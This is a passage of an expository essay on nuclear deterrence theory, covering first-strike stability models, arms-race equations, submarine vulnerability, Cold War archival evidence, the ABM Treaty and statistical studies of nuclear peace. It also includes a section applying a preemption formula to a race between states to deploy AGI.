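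Fear does compound in another version of the model, where it changes the chance of a mistaken attack. Each side has a warning system and decides how much evidence to require before treating a signal as an attack. Requiring less evidence means missing fewer real attacks but makes it more likely that a seagull will be mistaken for a bomber. A state that becomes more afraid will require less evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake and gives its rival a reason to require less evidence too.

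Schelling showed that the process settles down only if the product of the two sides' responses is less than one. Suppose that whenever one side's risk of a false alarm rises by one percentage point, the other lets its own rise by half a point. An initial increase of one point then grows to about 1.3 points. If each responds with nine-tenths of a point, it grows to about 5.3, and if they match each other point for point, it grows without limit in the model. Both sides would be better off with less sensitive systems. If they were equally likely to attack deliberately and had to have identical systems, they would do best with none, because the advantages of surprise cancel out while false alarms hurt both. This is an argument against launch on warning, although a state with vulnerable missiles may feel it has no alternative.

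Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, examined the worry that a government may see a first strike as its least bad choice once war seems likely enough, even if it knows it cannot escape retaliation. He identified four general conditions under which a crisis is completely stable, meaning that the chance of a general nuclear exchange is zero, even though whoever strikes first has an advantage. One of Schelling's variations illustrates how this is possible. If the two sides take turns and the risk of irrational attack is low, the side with the last turn has nothing more to fear and does not attack. The side that moves just before it knows this and does not attack either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn.

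Powell concluded that strategists had focused too narrowly on first-strike advantages, when stability depends on how several factors combine. He later extended his analysis to more than two nuclear powers. With *M* powers, a crisis remains completely stable if war has to seem more than (*M* − 1)/*M* likely before a first strike is justified. This threshold is one-half for two powers, two-thirds for three and four-fifths for five, so the condition gets harder to meet as the number of nuclear powers grows. These results concern deliberate decisions and do not cover the false alarms in Schelling's warning model.

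### What a first strike saves

Schelling's *h* represents everything about the two sides' weapons with a single number. Analysts in the 1980s tried to calculate the advantage of striking first from the weapons themselves. The simplest such calculation quantifies Jervis's point about missiles with several warheads. If an attacker aims two warheads at each silo, one missile with ten warheads can destroy five missiles. If those five also carry ten warheads each, the attacker has used ten warheads to destroy fifty.

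Suppose that each side has 100 missiles and that each warhead independently has an 80 percent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. Two warheads aimed at the same silo then have a 96 percent chance of destroying it.

| | Ten warheads per missile | One warhead per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles the attacker fires | 20 | 100 |
| Silos it can cover with two warheads | 100 | 50 |
| Missiles it destroys, on average | 96 | 48 |
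| Warheads the victim has left | 40 | 52 |
| Warheads the attacker has left | 800 | 0 |

In the first case the attacker has twenty times as many warheads left as its victim, and in the second it has disarmed itself. Both sides can calculate this, so in a crisis each has a reason to fire first. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), this is why the 2010 US Nuclear Posture Review favored removing the extra warheads from American land-based missiles.

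Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) developed a more general measure at RAND in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*. They defined first-strike stability as a situation in which neither superpower thinks the other has a motive to strike first in a crisis. Their measure compares how badly a superpower would fare if it struck first with how badly it could fare if it waited and risked an enemy first strike. They considered first-strike stability a more demanding test than deterrence.

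Canavan (1997), in *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces*, writes out this comparison for two equal forces, using a way of combining the costs that Kent and DeValk had proposed in 1986. Each side has *M* missiles with *m* warheads each. The attacker aims a fraction *f* of its warheads at missiles and the rest at "value," meaning cities and whatever else the other side most wants to keep. If *p* is the chance that one warhead destroys the missile it is aimed at, then

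- the first strike on value is *F* = (1 − *f*)*mM* warheads
- the retaliation is *S* = *mM*(1 − *p*)^(*fm*) warheads

A side's costs have two parts: the damage it suffers, and the damage it wanted to inflict but could not. The constant *L* is the weight on the second part, and 1/*k* is roughly the number of value targets on each side. The cost of going first, *C*₁, and the cost of going second, *C*₂, are

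*C*₁ = (1 − e^(−*kS*) + *L*e^(−*kF*)) / (1 + *L*)

*C*₂ = (1 − e^(−*kF*) + *L*e^(−*kS*)) / (1 + *L*)

The stability index is the ratio *C*₁/*C*₂. A state gains little by going first when the index is near one, and a lot when it is low.

One example has 1,000 missiles on each side, 1,000 value targets, a 60 percent kill probability and equal weight on both parts of the cost. If each missile has three warheads and the attacker aims 70 percent of them at missiles, 900 warheads land on the victim's value targets, the victim retaliates with about 440, and the index is about 0.6. If each missile has one warhead, Canavan finds that the attacker does best to aim only about a quarter of them at missiles. Then 750 warheads land on value targets, the victim retaliates with about 800, and the index is slightly above one. With three warheads per missile, greater accuracy lowers Canavan's index from about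 one at a kill probability of 0.4 to about 0.25 at a very high one.

The index can mislead when arsenals are small. At 100 missiles a side, Canavan finds that three-warhead missiles are nearly as stable as single-warhead ones, with an index of about 0.9. The attacker would put about 135 warheads on value targets and receive about 66 in return, so it would halve the damage to itself by striking first. The index is near one only because neither strike comes close to covering 1,000 targets. If hitting 200 targets is enough to destroy a society, a number within Glaser's range, the same strikes produce an index of about 0.65.

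The results also depend on the choice of index. Canavan notes that American analysts mostly use the ratio of the two costs or the difference between them, and that these generally agree. Some Russian analyses, and those based on assured destruction, use *C*₂ alone, and their results disagree strongly with the others.

Kent's conclusions are less sensitive to such choices. The superpowers' forces of the late 1980s were not unduly unstable, but cutting their numbers would do little for stability and might reduce it, because the types of weapons and their basing matter more than how many there are. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, added missile defenses and found that a nationwide system on either side generally erodes first-strike stability. They thought some level of defense might stop an accidental launch or a smaller power's attack without eroding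 stability, but that the first phase of the planned American system exceeded that level. Best and Bracken (1995), in *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World*, extended the method to all the major nuclear powers and every coalition they could form.

In *Impact of a Reduced Nuclear Weapons Stockpile on Strategic Stability*, Chrzanowski (1991), who worked on such models at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, called their main lesson, the importance of basing forces so that they survive, self-evident. The detailed results depend on how many weapons are on alert, whether land-based missiles launch promptly, and which targets a retaliation has to cover. He estimated that in a bad case, with American forces at their ordinary readiness and no prompt launch, about 2,500 warheads would still reach their targets after the cuts then under negotiation, which he considered sufficient. But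 he warned that because smaller arsenals have less redundancy, the United States would be much closer to having too few warheads if better Soviet submarine hunting or a fault common to the whole fleet made its submarine force ineffective.

### Whether more missiles can mean less danger

Schelling had already noticed that the danger of surprise attack can be a reason for an arms-control treaty to allow more missiles, rather than fewer as usually assumed. Suppose a state needs 50 missiles to survive an attack, and each attacking warhead has an even chance of destroying one. If the state has 100 missiles, its enemy needs about 100 warheads to reduce them to 50. If it has 400, the enemy must halve the force three times, which takes about 1,200 warheads, or three per missile. The larger force is therefore harder to disarm even if the enemy's arsenal grows in proportion.

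Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito made this into a theory of arms races, starting from a model of how a missile war would proceed. Brito and Intriligator (1974), in *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race*, give its equations. For country *i* at war with country *j*,

d*M*ᵢ/d*t* = −αᵢ*M*ᵢ − αⱼβⱼ*M*ⱼ*f*ᵢ

d*N*ᵢ/d*t* = αⱼ(1 − βⱼ)*M*ⱼ*v*ᵢ

Here *M* is a country's stock of missiles, *N* is its casualties, and α is the rate at which it fires. It aims a fraction β of its missiles at the other side's missiles and the rest at cities. Each missile fired at country *i*'s missiles destroys *f*ᵢ of them, and each one fired at its cities causes *v*ᵢ casualties. In the first equation, a country loses missiles by firing them and by having them destroyed. In the second, its casualties come from the missiles the other side aims at its cities.

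If each country chooses its targets and rate of fire to get the best outcome, it fires first at enemy missiles and then switches once to cities. It fires at its maximum rate until it stops. The 1974 version adds the time missiles take to arrive and each side's uncertainty about which enemy silos are already empty. As the war goes on, more silos are empty, so attacking them is worth less. Under the paper's conditions, there is a level of arms at which both countries stop building. This level is stable if each country responds only to what the other has now, but it may not be if they try to forecast each other's buildup.

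A simplified version shows what this implies for deterrence. Suppose an attacker fires everything it has at the other side's missiles and each of its missiles destroys *f* of them. A country with *M* missiles, facing a rival with *M*ʹ, deters that rival if

*M* − *fM*ʹ ≥ *n*

where *n* is the number of missiles it needs to do unacceptable damage. Let *f* be 0.5 and *n* be 100. With 150 missiles each, either side would have only 75 left after an attack, so neither deters the other. With 400 each, either would have 200 left, and both are secure. An arms race from 150 to 400 therefore leads to mutual deterrence, and disarmament from 400 to 150 leads out of it. The route matters as well. If one side reaches 400 while the other still has 150, the stronger side can destroy all of the weaker side's missiles.

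Intriligator and Brito (1984) concluded in *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?* that an arms race can lead to peace or to war, and so can disarmament, depending on the sizes of the arsenals at the start and end. They thought the American and Soviet buildups of the 1960s and 1970s had made war less likely and had also insured both countries against improvements in each other's weapons. In a simplified model, if *f*, the fraction of missiles an attack destroys, rises from 0.5 to 0.6, two countries with 200 missiles each would have 80 left and could no longer deter each other, while two countries with 400 each would have 160 left and still could.

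Missiles can also improve so much that adding more no longer helps. If each missile can destroy one or more of the other side's, no equal number of missiles on both sides is enough. The ten-warhead missile in the earlier calculation destroys five, so adding more of them makes matters worse. Intriligator and Brito therefore found that a race in the quality of weapons can promote crisis instability. A sensor that finds hidden missiles would have the same effect, since *f* depends on finding the target as well as hitting it.

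Most published alternatives to Intriligator and Brito's model reach the opposite conclusion about arsenal size. *Arms Races and War Initiation* (Mayer 1986) disputes their assumptions about when a country would start or refrain from a nuclear attack and about what a nuclear war would be like. Mayer built two sets of alternative models, and most of them suggest that arms races are unlikely to produce a stable peace. Disarming to moderate levels would not increase the chance of war and might well reduce it. In at least one of the models, there may be no situation of mutual deterrence. Mayer agreed that almost complete disarmament is dangerous if security means being able to inflict painful retaliation. He found more generally that models of this kind are highly sensitive to their assumptions, which is a reason to distrust his own alternatives as policy advice too.

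Kugler and Zagare (1990), in *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence*, disputed the model on historical grounds. Intriligator and Brito thought the superpowers became secure from each other around 1974. The model implies that before then there was a period when neither could deter the other and another when only the stronger could. Kugler and Zagare asked why no war broke out in those years. The United States may have been content with the status quo and had no wish to attack, but Kugler and Zagare did not think the same could be true of the Soviet Union in its quarrel with China, whose nuclear force was still small. They concluded that the model's best explanation for the absence of a Soviet strike is luck.

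This objection is weaker than it looks because the model identifies when a country is not deterred, and such a country may still have many reasons not to start a nuclear war. The objection does show that the model cannot measure how dangerous the unstable periods were. Kugler and Zagare preferred a theory in which leaders weigh marginal gains and losses, however destructive war would be in absolute terms. On this theory, the risk of a major war is highest when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the dominant power or has just overtaken it, so nuclear parity can bring war as well as peace. Their evidence came from earlier conventional wars, and even there only about half of the recorded transitions between major powers led to war. It is disputed whether this pattern holds for rivals who can destroy each other's societies.

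Part of the disagreement may come from different assumptions about what each side knows. Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, found that larger weapon stocks always deter when both sides see the situation the same way. When their assessments differ and each has to worry about the other's, adding weapons can make peace either easier or harder to sustain. More weapons make war more destructive, which discourages it, but they can also increase the disadvantage of being struck first. Real governments face this uncertainty about each other's assessments, so the missile-war equations alone are not enough to show that building more missiles is safer.

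### Ten submarines and one breakthrough

None of these models deals directly with a retaliatory force that is nearly impossible to find until, perhaps, it becomes easy to find. A formula from Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes a simple calculation possible. A state that is considering a first strike would gain a prize worth *V* if the strike disarms its rival completely, which happens with probability π. If the strike fails, retaliation costs the state *D*. The attack itself costs *I* in any case, and not attacking is worth zero. The attack is worthwhile only if π*V* is larger than (1 − π)*D* + *I*, so the prize has to be worth more than

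*V** = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

Suppose an attack causes the attacker a loss of 1 and retaliation causes a loss of 100. The rival has ten submarines, and the attacker destroys each with probability *p*. If the ten attempts are independent, the attacker destroys all of them with probability π = *p*¹⁰. At *p* = 0.9, π is about 0.35, so the attack has a positive expected payoff only if the gain from destroying all ten exceeds a threshold of (1 + 0.65 × 100)/0.35, or about 190.

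Independence is a strong assumption. It fits an attacker that has to track each boat separately and might lose any one of them. But a breakthrough in sensing that makes one submarine visible might make all of them visible. In the extreme case, the attacker finds every boat or none, and π equals *p*.

| Chance of destroying a given submarine | Chance of destroying all ten, if independent | Threshold prize, if independent | Threshold prize, if all or none |
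|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | about 103,000 | 102 |
| 0.9 | 35% | about 190 | about 12 |
| 0.99 | 90% | about 12 | about 2 |

If each submarine's survival is independent of the others', even an attacker that is 90 percent sure of destroying any one of them needs a prize worth almost twice what it would lose in retaliation. If the submarines all survive or are all destroyed together, the threshold falls from 190 percent of that loss to 12 percent, even though each submarine is as likely to survive as before.

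Adding submarines helps only if the attacker's chances of destroying each boat are independent. Twenty boats instead of ten would raise the threshold at *p* = 0.9 from 190 to about 730, but if a single breakthrough finds them all, twenty are no safer than one. The possibility of such a breakthrough can also dominate the calculation. Suppose the attacker normally has a 50 percent chance against each boat, but there is a 10 percent chance that its new sensors reveal the whole fleet. The threshold falls from about 103,000 to about 900. The average quality of the other side's submarine hunting therefore matters less to a planner than whether one discovery could defeat every boat at once. The probability of such a discovery depends on physics and engineering that the formula does not model.

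The example leaves out several things that would change these numbers. One is that the rival may have silos, bombers or mobile missiles as well as submarines, and the attacker would have to destroy those too. If the attacker has a one-in-ten chance of doing so, its chance of complete success is only 9 percent even with the all-or-none breakthrough at *p* = 0.9, and the threshold rises from 12 back to about 1,000. A second kind of launcher with a different weakness adds far more to deterrence than another ten submarines.

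The formula also assumes that one surviving submarine does as much harm as ten. If each surviving boat did a tenth of the full damage, the threshold for independent boats at *p* = 0.9 would be about 32 rather than 190, because on average only one boat would be left. The all-or-none threshold would stay at 12. For submarines that carry dozens of warheads each, the formula's assumption is probably closer to the truth.

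Attackers do not know *p*, either. Uncertainty about it can make a strike more attractive to an attacker that simply compares expected gains and losses, as in this formula. Suppose the attacker thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1. The average is still 0.9, but the attacker's chance of complete success is now about 55 percent, because there is a 50 percent chance that its method works perfectly. The threshold falls from 190 to about 82. Uncertainty about whether a method works applies to every boat at once, so it has the same effect as a shared breakthrough. A real leader might instead refuse to gamble because of this uncertainty. No government can rehearse an attack on ten submarines at sea, and leaders may not trust an untested estimate.

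Finally, the formula gives not attacking a value of zero, which assumes that the state does not expect to be attacked. If it thought waiting carried a 5 percent chance of suffering damage worth 100, the all-or-none threshold at *p* = 0.9 would fall from about 12 to about 7. Schelling and Kent were trying to measure this fear of being attacked, which matters most when the threshold is already low.

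### A race in which nobody can retaliate

Tan uses the nuclear formula as a contrast to a race between two states to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. Here π is the chance that the AGI is aligned, or does what its makers intend, and *D* is the cost of the catastrophe if it is not. The loser gets a share *S* of the prize, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The state that deploys first can expect

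(1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

and the other can expect

*S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe appears in both expressions because it would harm both states equally, so it doesn't affect which position is better. Each state would rather be first whenever *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), which does not depend on *D*. Tan concludes that there is no equivalent of a second strike. If the first state succeeds, its AI lets it dominate the other in every domain, and if it fails, both are ruined. The threat of retaliation gives the first state no reason to hold back in either case.

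Deployment is worthwhile in its own right only when *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π). When *S* is zero, this is the same as the nuclear threshold. With *I* = 1, *D* = 100 and an even chance of alignment, that threshold is 102, while the threshold for wanting to be first is 2. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region" because each state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, the upper threshold rises to 1,002 and the lower one stays at 2, so the region grows.

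The danger can even speed up the race if a government believes its own AGI is safer than its rival's. Its incentive to go first then grows by the difference between the two chances of alignment, multiplied by *D*. A government that puts its own chance at 55 percent and its rival's at 45 would gain 10 this way, more than the cost of deploying, so it would go first even if the AGI were worth nothing.

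The outcome depends on what a state expects if it waits. In the nuclear formula, waiting preserves peace and is worth zero. In the AGI race, Tan assumes that the other state will deploy. Suppose that *V* is 50 and the other numbers are as above. Deploying first is worth −26, letting the rival deploy first is worth −50, and both states get zero if neither deploys. A state should therefore deploy first if it is sure its rival will deploy, and hold back if it is sure its rival will hold back. This is the Stag Hunt that Jervis used for the security dilemma, and here the size of the catastrophe matters because it determines how much the two states would gain from mutual restraint. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found stable cooperation when the expected cost of misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first, but replies that their model describes the choice before a race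 begins, while the new one describes a race already under way. Tan's result therefore shows that the threat of catastrophe cannot stop a race between states that have given up on restraint, but leaves open whether they have to give up on it.

Tan also proposes making states share the prize. With the numbers above, the gap between the two thresholds closes only when the loser receives about 49.5 percent of it, nearly as much as the winner. Proposals to deter an AI race by threatening sabotage are instead meant to provide the missing retaliation.

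Tan's assumption that the loser ends up with almost nothing (*S* ≈ 0) is also doubtful if the loser has nuclear weapons. A state that falls behind in AI but keeps ten undetected submarines can still threaten the winner with retaliation, and would keep far more of its independence than the assumption implies. The race would have no second strike only if the winner's AI could find those submarines, stop their missiles or cut them off from orders to fire.

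## What Cold War archives and statistical studies show

In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution*, Jervis wrote that if his theory was right, the superpowers would stay at peace and seldom face a crisis. Neither would push its advantages very far, the status quo would hold without much effort, and the outcome of disputes would not depend on who had more weapons. The arms competition should also have faded once both sides could retaliate, because a state that can neither disarm its rival nor protect its own cities gains nothing by continuing to try.

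The political predictions were fairly accurate. The United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other, and after the early 1960s they had no crisis as dangerous as those over Berlin and Cuba. The prediction about weapons failed. As Green shows in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), the United States spent heavily on missiles accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos, returned several times to missile and civil defense, and planned for a long nuclear war with repeated strikes. A decade of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced little beyond very high numerical ceilings.

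Milne (2017), in *Hope Springs Eternal*, found that neither the US nor the Soviet government ever settled on the view that mutual vulnerability would last, and each kept trying to escape it. She thinks the technical basis for a durable balance existed by the early to mid-1960s. Either these leaders misjudged their situation, or it was less secure than the theory assumes.

### Tracking submarines and mobile missiles

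The Soviet retaliatory force was easier to find than most outside experts believed. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) uses declassified histories and officials' recollections to reconstruct the American effort to find it.

Early Soviet missile submarines carried short-range missiles, so they had to sail far into the Atlantic to threaten the United States. They passed through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the US Navy could listen for them with SOSUS, a network of hydrophones on the seabed. Sound travels more slowly in the layer between the warm surface water and the high-pressure depths, and this layer traps sound and carries it for hundreds of miles. SOSUS gave the Navy a submarine's rough position, and patrol aircraft or a quiet attack submarine then went to find it. An attack submarine could sometimes follow its target for a whole patrol.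 In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with the boats they were following. IUSSCAA's *Open Source Document That Discusses Soviet Knowledge of SOSUS* quotes an account that attributes the Americans' success in tracking the Yankee class partly to its strict departure schedule.

In the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced Delta-class submarines, whose missiles could reach the United States from waters close to home. Soviet warships could protect the submarines there, and the sea was too shallow for sound to carry far. The US Navy responded by towing long sonar arrays behind ships, deploying temporary fields of sensors and, allegedly, tapping Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later said he had felt able to do "something quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarines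 on short notice.

Mobile missiles were a harder problem. When the Soviet Union deployed the road-mobile SS-25 in 1985, President Reagan ordered an urgent program to attack such targets. According to a declassified National Security Agency history, the goal was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the force. An SS-25 traveled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and an armed escort, and Long and Green think these vehicles used their radios often enough for analysts to learn their habits over months of listening. In a war, American missiles would have had to blanket the area where a launcher was thought to be before it could drive away. A 1988 analysis found that the Air Force could cut the time to retarget ten Minuteman missiles to just under 12 minutes. A stealth drone designed to watch the launchers continuously never entered service.

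The evidence is much stronger for submarines than for mobile missiles. Records of operations exist for submarines, but the evidence for mobile missiles is mostly requirements, budgets and inferences, and the agency's history is missing two pages about results, which censors removed. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praised the research but expected skeptics to object to how often it relies on words such as "likely" and "could have." If the Soviet Union had 200 single-warhead mobile missiles, meeting the official standard of destroying 50 to 75 percent of them would still have left 50 to 100.

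Long and Green claim only that American intelligence was far better than most experts thought, and take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any date. Experts had underestimated American intelligence before. In the 1950s most RAND strategists assumed that the United States could not find Soviet air bases, while a secret project was helping the Air Force target them by debriefing more than 300,000 people returning from the Soviet Union. Andrew Marshall, one of the few RAND analysts who knew this, complained in 1960 that his colleagues looked like "babes in the woods" to Air Force audiences. Public agreement that a force is well hidden is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because people who know otherwise usually cannot say so.

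There is also evidence on the other side from the 1991 Gulf War, when the United States flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers and could not confirm that it had destroyed a single one. Long and Green reply that nobody had mapped the launch sites beforehand, that the crews avoided radio by using landlines and couriers, and that the attackers used conventional weapons, which have to land much closer to their targets than nuclear ones. These differences are real, but a nuclear state could also avoid radio if it accepted slower and less reliable contact with its missile crews.

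### What Soviet leaders feared

Moscow's estimates of its own forces matter more to the theory than Washington's, because a government acts on what it believes about its forces. Austin Long, writing in Gavin's roundtable, summarizes research that he and Green published in 2017 on Soviet reactions to the late Cold War balance. In a memorandum from the 1980s, a senior adviser to the Soviet defense ministry estimated that the land-based missile force could hit 80 targets in retaliation, rising to 100 by 1995 and 150 by 2000. The ministry had calculated that it needed to hit 200. An American intelligence review declassified in 2015 also judged the Soviet force of the late 1970s "highly vulnerable" to a surprise attack, although it had more than 7,000 strategic weapons.

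The destruction of eighty targets would still have been a catastrophe for the United States, and eighty is within the range that Glaser considers enough to bring down a society. The estimate also leaves out submarines. It is therefore good evidence that some Soviet officials doubted their deterrent, but not that an American president could have attacked safely.

Soviet pessimism went beyond warhead counts. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff, said that American children played with computers while the Soviet defense ministry did not have one in every office, and that his country could not catch up in modern arms without an economic revolution. The Soviet Union was probably already spending between 16 and 25 percent of its national product on the competition, against at most 7 or 8 percent for the United States. Soviet early-warning systems were too weak to make launch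 on warning dependable. Only the general secretary could authorize a launch, and he had no clear successor if he was killed. American intelligence later learned that this had caused considerable anxiety in the Soviet military after Leonid Brezhnev died in November 1982. The Soviet Union built Perimetr, a semi-automatic system that could permit a launch under certain conditions once leaders had switched it on.

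These worries grew into a war scare. Yuri Andropov, Brezhnev's successor, feared that the United States might be preparing a surprise attack and ordered a large intelligence effort to detect one. Many accounts say that a NATO exercise in November 1983, Able Archer 83, nearly provoked a preemptive Soviet strike. Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* disputes this, and Long also thinks historians have probably overstated the exercise's role. The case for a broader Soviet fear in those years does not depend on the exercise.

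In the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, nearly all the Soviet officials said they had expected an American first strike. They based this partly on satellite photographs, which showed that American missile silos had fairly light protection and were close to each other and to their control centers. The Soviet high command concluded that missiles so easy to destroy must be meant for firing first. The Americans are very unlikely to have intended that message, since a vulnerable silo mainly endangers its owner.

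Here the security dilemma operated between two countries that each had thousands of nuclear weapons. This partly supports Jervis, who had classed accurate missiles and submarine hunting as threatening, but it counts against his assumption that the superpowers had permanently secure forces. Long concludes that MAD is not constant.

### Why the United States kept competing

Green explains the American side of the arms race by the "delicate nuclear balance," a phrase he takes from Wohlstetter. Officials could not be sure that their secure forces would remain secure as technology advanced, or that Soviet leaders accepted the logic of MAD. A 1975 intelligence estimate judged that the Soviets probably expected their civil defenses to preserve a core of political and economic leaders. A state in this position may compete just to keep its place, or it may hope for an advantage that reassures its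 allies, strengthens its hand in a crisis or strains its rival's economy.

Green argues that how a state competes depends on its "constitutional fitness," meaning how well its political system can raise and direct resources compared with its rival's. American leaders thought the Soviet command economy could build more weapons than the United States, because Congress would not pay for an unlimited buildup, but they trusted their own advantage in technology. Green concludes that they therefore sought treaties that capped the number of launchers and left multiple warheads, accuracy and cruise missiles mostly unrestricted. James Schlesinger, as secretary of defense, told his British counterpart that one attraction of cruise missiles was that they made a treaty harder to verify. That remark is hard to reconcile with the idea that officials saw arms control mainly as a way to stabilize the balance.

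Green tested this theory on four sets of American decisions between 1969 and 1979, using about 20,000 pages of archival documents. Lieber and Press argue more broadly in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) that secure arsenals are hard to build, that rivals can undermine them, and that even a secure arsenal does not free a state from fear of conventional attack. Each of these gives rational governments a reason to keep competing. Glaser, in Gavin's roundtable, thinks they attack too strong a version of the theory, which never held that a secure force stays secure without upkeep. In his reading, the theory predicts that two capable superpowers will preserve MAD by responding to each other, and that the competition will be mild. The Cold War superpowers did preserve MAD in this way, but their competition was not mild.

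Some of the American effort was based on a mistaken view of the Soviet threat. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) attributes the American buildup of the late 1970s and early 1980s largely to the Soviet missile program of the 1970s, which made the United States feel vulnerable, and argues that the danger was not real. Jervis agrees that American fears of usable Soviet superiority were unwarranted, and adds that the Soviets had more reason to worry. Each side thus overestimated the other while the Soviet Union, the weaker side, was losing ground.

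### The defenders' replies

Jervis, defending the theory, originally explained the evidence of competition by arguing that leaders misunderstood their position. He called this "conventionalization," the habit of thinking about nuclear weapons with ideas from earlier wars, in which destroying the enemy's forces protects one's own country. The archives weaken this explanation for the Soviet Union, whose fears had a technical basis. The explanation is stronger for the United States, which could not have escaped terrible retaliation even by the most pessimistic Soviet estimate.

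Another answer is that presidents understood MAD, but the armed services, arms manufacturers and hawkish politicians wanted more weapons and usually got them. Green objects that scholars have asserted this more often than tested it. He found in the files of three administrations that civilian leaders chose counterforce for strategic reasons, with little sign that the military forced it on them.

Scott Sagan, reviewing Green's book in a *Texas National Security Review* roundtable, thinks Green gives civilians too much credit for control. In 1974 the White House ordered war plans that could spare Soviet cities, so that the remaining threat to them would help end a limited war. Officials discovered in the 1980s that military planners had defined "city" so narrowly that a strike meant to spare cities would have destroyed all of them. This is strong evidence that the military controlled the details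 of targeting, but it does less to explain why presidents approved the MX and Trident missiles. Glaser also finds Green's evidence on the military's role too thin, but he concedes that the steady civilian support for counterforce remains a puzzle (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021, *Roundtable XXIII-11*).

Defenders can still answer that the theory is mainly about what states should do, so showing that states did something else cannot refute it. Jervis acknowledges in Gavin's roundtable that he wrote partly to change American policy, and that he said less than he might have about officials rejecting his theory because discussing it further would have weakened his case. But if MAD was robust, it is unclear why the extra weapons were dangerous instead of merely wasteful. Schlesinger made this argument in office, saying that if large differences in forces are tolerable, his new programs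 would neither upset the balance nor start an arms race. The best reply is that the programs did both because they frightened Moscow, but that is plausible only if Soviet forces were somewhat vulnerable, as the revisionist historians argue.

By 2020 Jervis had acknowledged that he had simply assumed both sides could easily keep secure forces, which was untrue of the Soviet Union, and that American leaders had hoped to escape MAD more than he had realized. He also became more sympathetic to their motives, because a president who might have to fight a nuclear war will want some way to limit the damage. He still held that leaders on both sides behaved in crises as though any nuclear war would be a disaster, whatever their planners were buying.

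Green's book does not dispute that nuclear advantages failed to decide crises. Fiona Cunningham, a reviewer in Talmadge and colleagues' roundtable, argues that this leaves a gap, because the benefits he lists for competing, such as deterring crises and reassuring allies, only make sense if a better arsenal would affect how a rival behaves in a crisis.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a clear case of two rivals agreeing to stay vulnerable. It banned nationwide missile defenses and allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors each. A 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States defended a missile field in North Dakota, but shut the site down in 1976, within months of finishing it. Interceptors on this scale could protect very few people against arsenals of thousands of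 warheads.

In Gavin's roundtable, Lawrence Freedman treats the talks of the 1970s as evidence that the Soviet Union came to accept mutual vulnerability as permanent, after at first dismissing McNamara's case against defenses. If he is right, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is close to what Jervis would have prescribed, since Jervis considered city defenses mainly offensive.

Green treats the treaty as only a possible exception to the pattern of competition, and there are reasons to doubt even that. In 1969 the American interceptor program survived in the Senate only because the vice president broke a tie. A president who expected Congress to stop funding defenses had reason to trade them away while he could still get Soviet concessions in return. Multiple warheads had also made defense look hopeless, so each side gave up little protection that it could actually have had. The treaty also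 did not restrict accurate missiles or submarine hunting, which the United States kept pursuing as other ways to escape vulnerability.

*Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that American negotiators in the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks of the 1980s used the idea of strategic stability to shift the nuclear balance in their country's favor, and that the 1991 treaty reflected Washington's version of stability rather than a compromise with Moscow's.

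The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years, through the Reagan administration's attempt to develop defenses in space. That program alarmed Soviet leaders, who already expected few of their weapons to survive a first strike. Andropov considered building underwater weapons that no space-based shield could stop, and in 2018 Russia unveiled a nuclear-armed torpedo of that kind. President George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty in 2002, when Russia was much weaker. Rivals can therefore agree to remain vulnerable to each other for decades, but this agreement did not outlast the equality that had made escaping that vulnerability look hopeless.

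### What the statistical studies found

Researchers can use archives to learn why a few governments acted as they did, and statistics to test whether nuclear-armed states in general fight less, or get their way more often, than other states.

The political scientist Robert Rauchhaus published the best-known test of nuclear peace in 2009. He compared pairs of countries year by year over more than a century, using a regression method that accounts for the similarity between consecutive years in a pair's history. When both countries had nuclear weapons, war between them was far less likely, but smaller disputes were not. When only one had nuclear weapons, both disputes and war were more likely.

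Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller reexamined this result in 2015. They noted that it implied nuclear pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war, an implausible figure that comes from a gap in the data. When a group contains no wars, the best-fitting estimate is that war is impossible, and a standard regression can then produce an enormous and meaningless effect. Using methods suited to this problem, Bell and Miller found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars, or significantly more or less likely to have smaller disputes. There are too few such pairs to detect a moderate effect, so these findings do not show that nuclear weapons have no effect. Pairs with one nuclear state had more low-level conflict but not more war, apparently because states widen their interests after they get the bomb.

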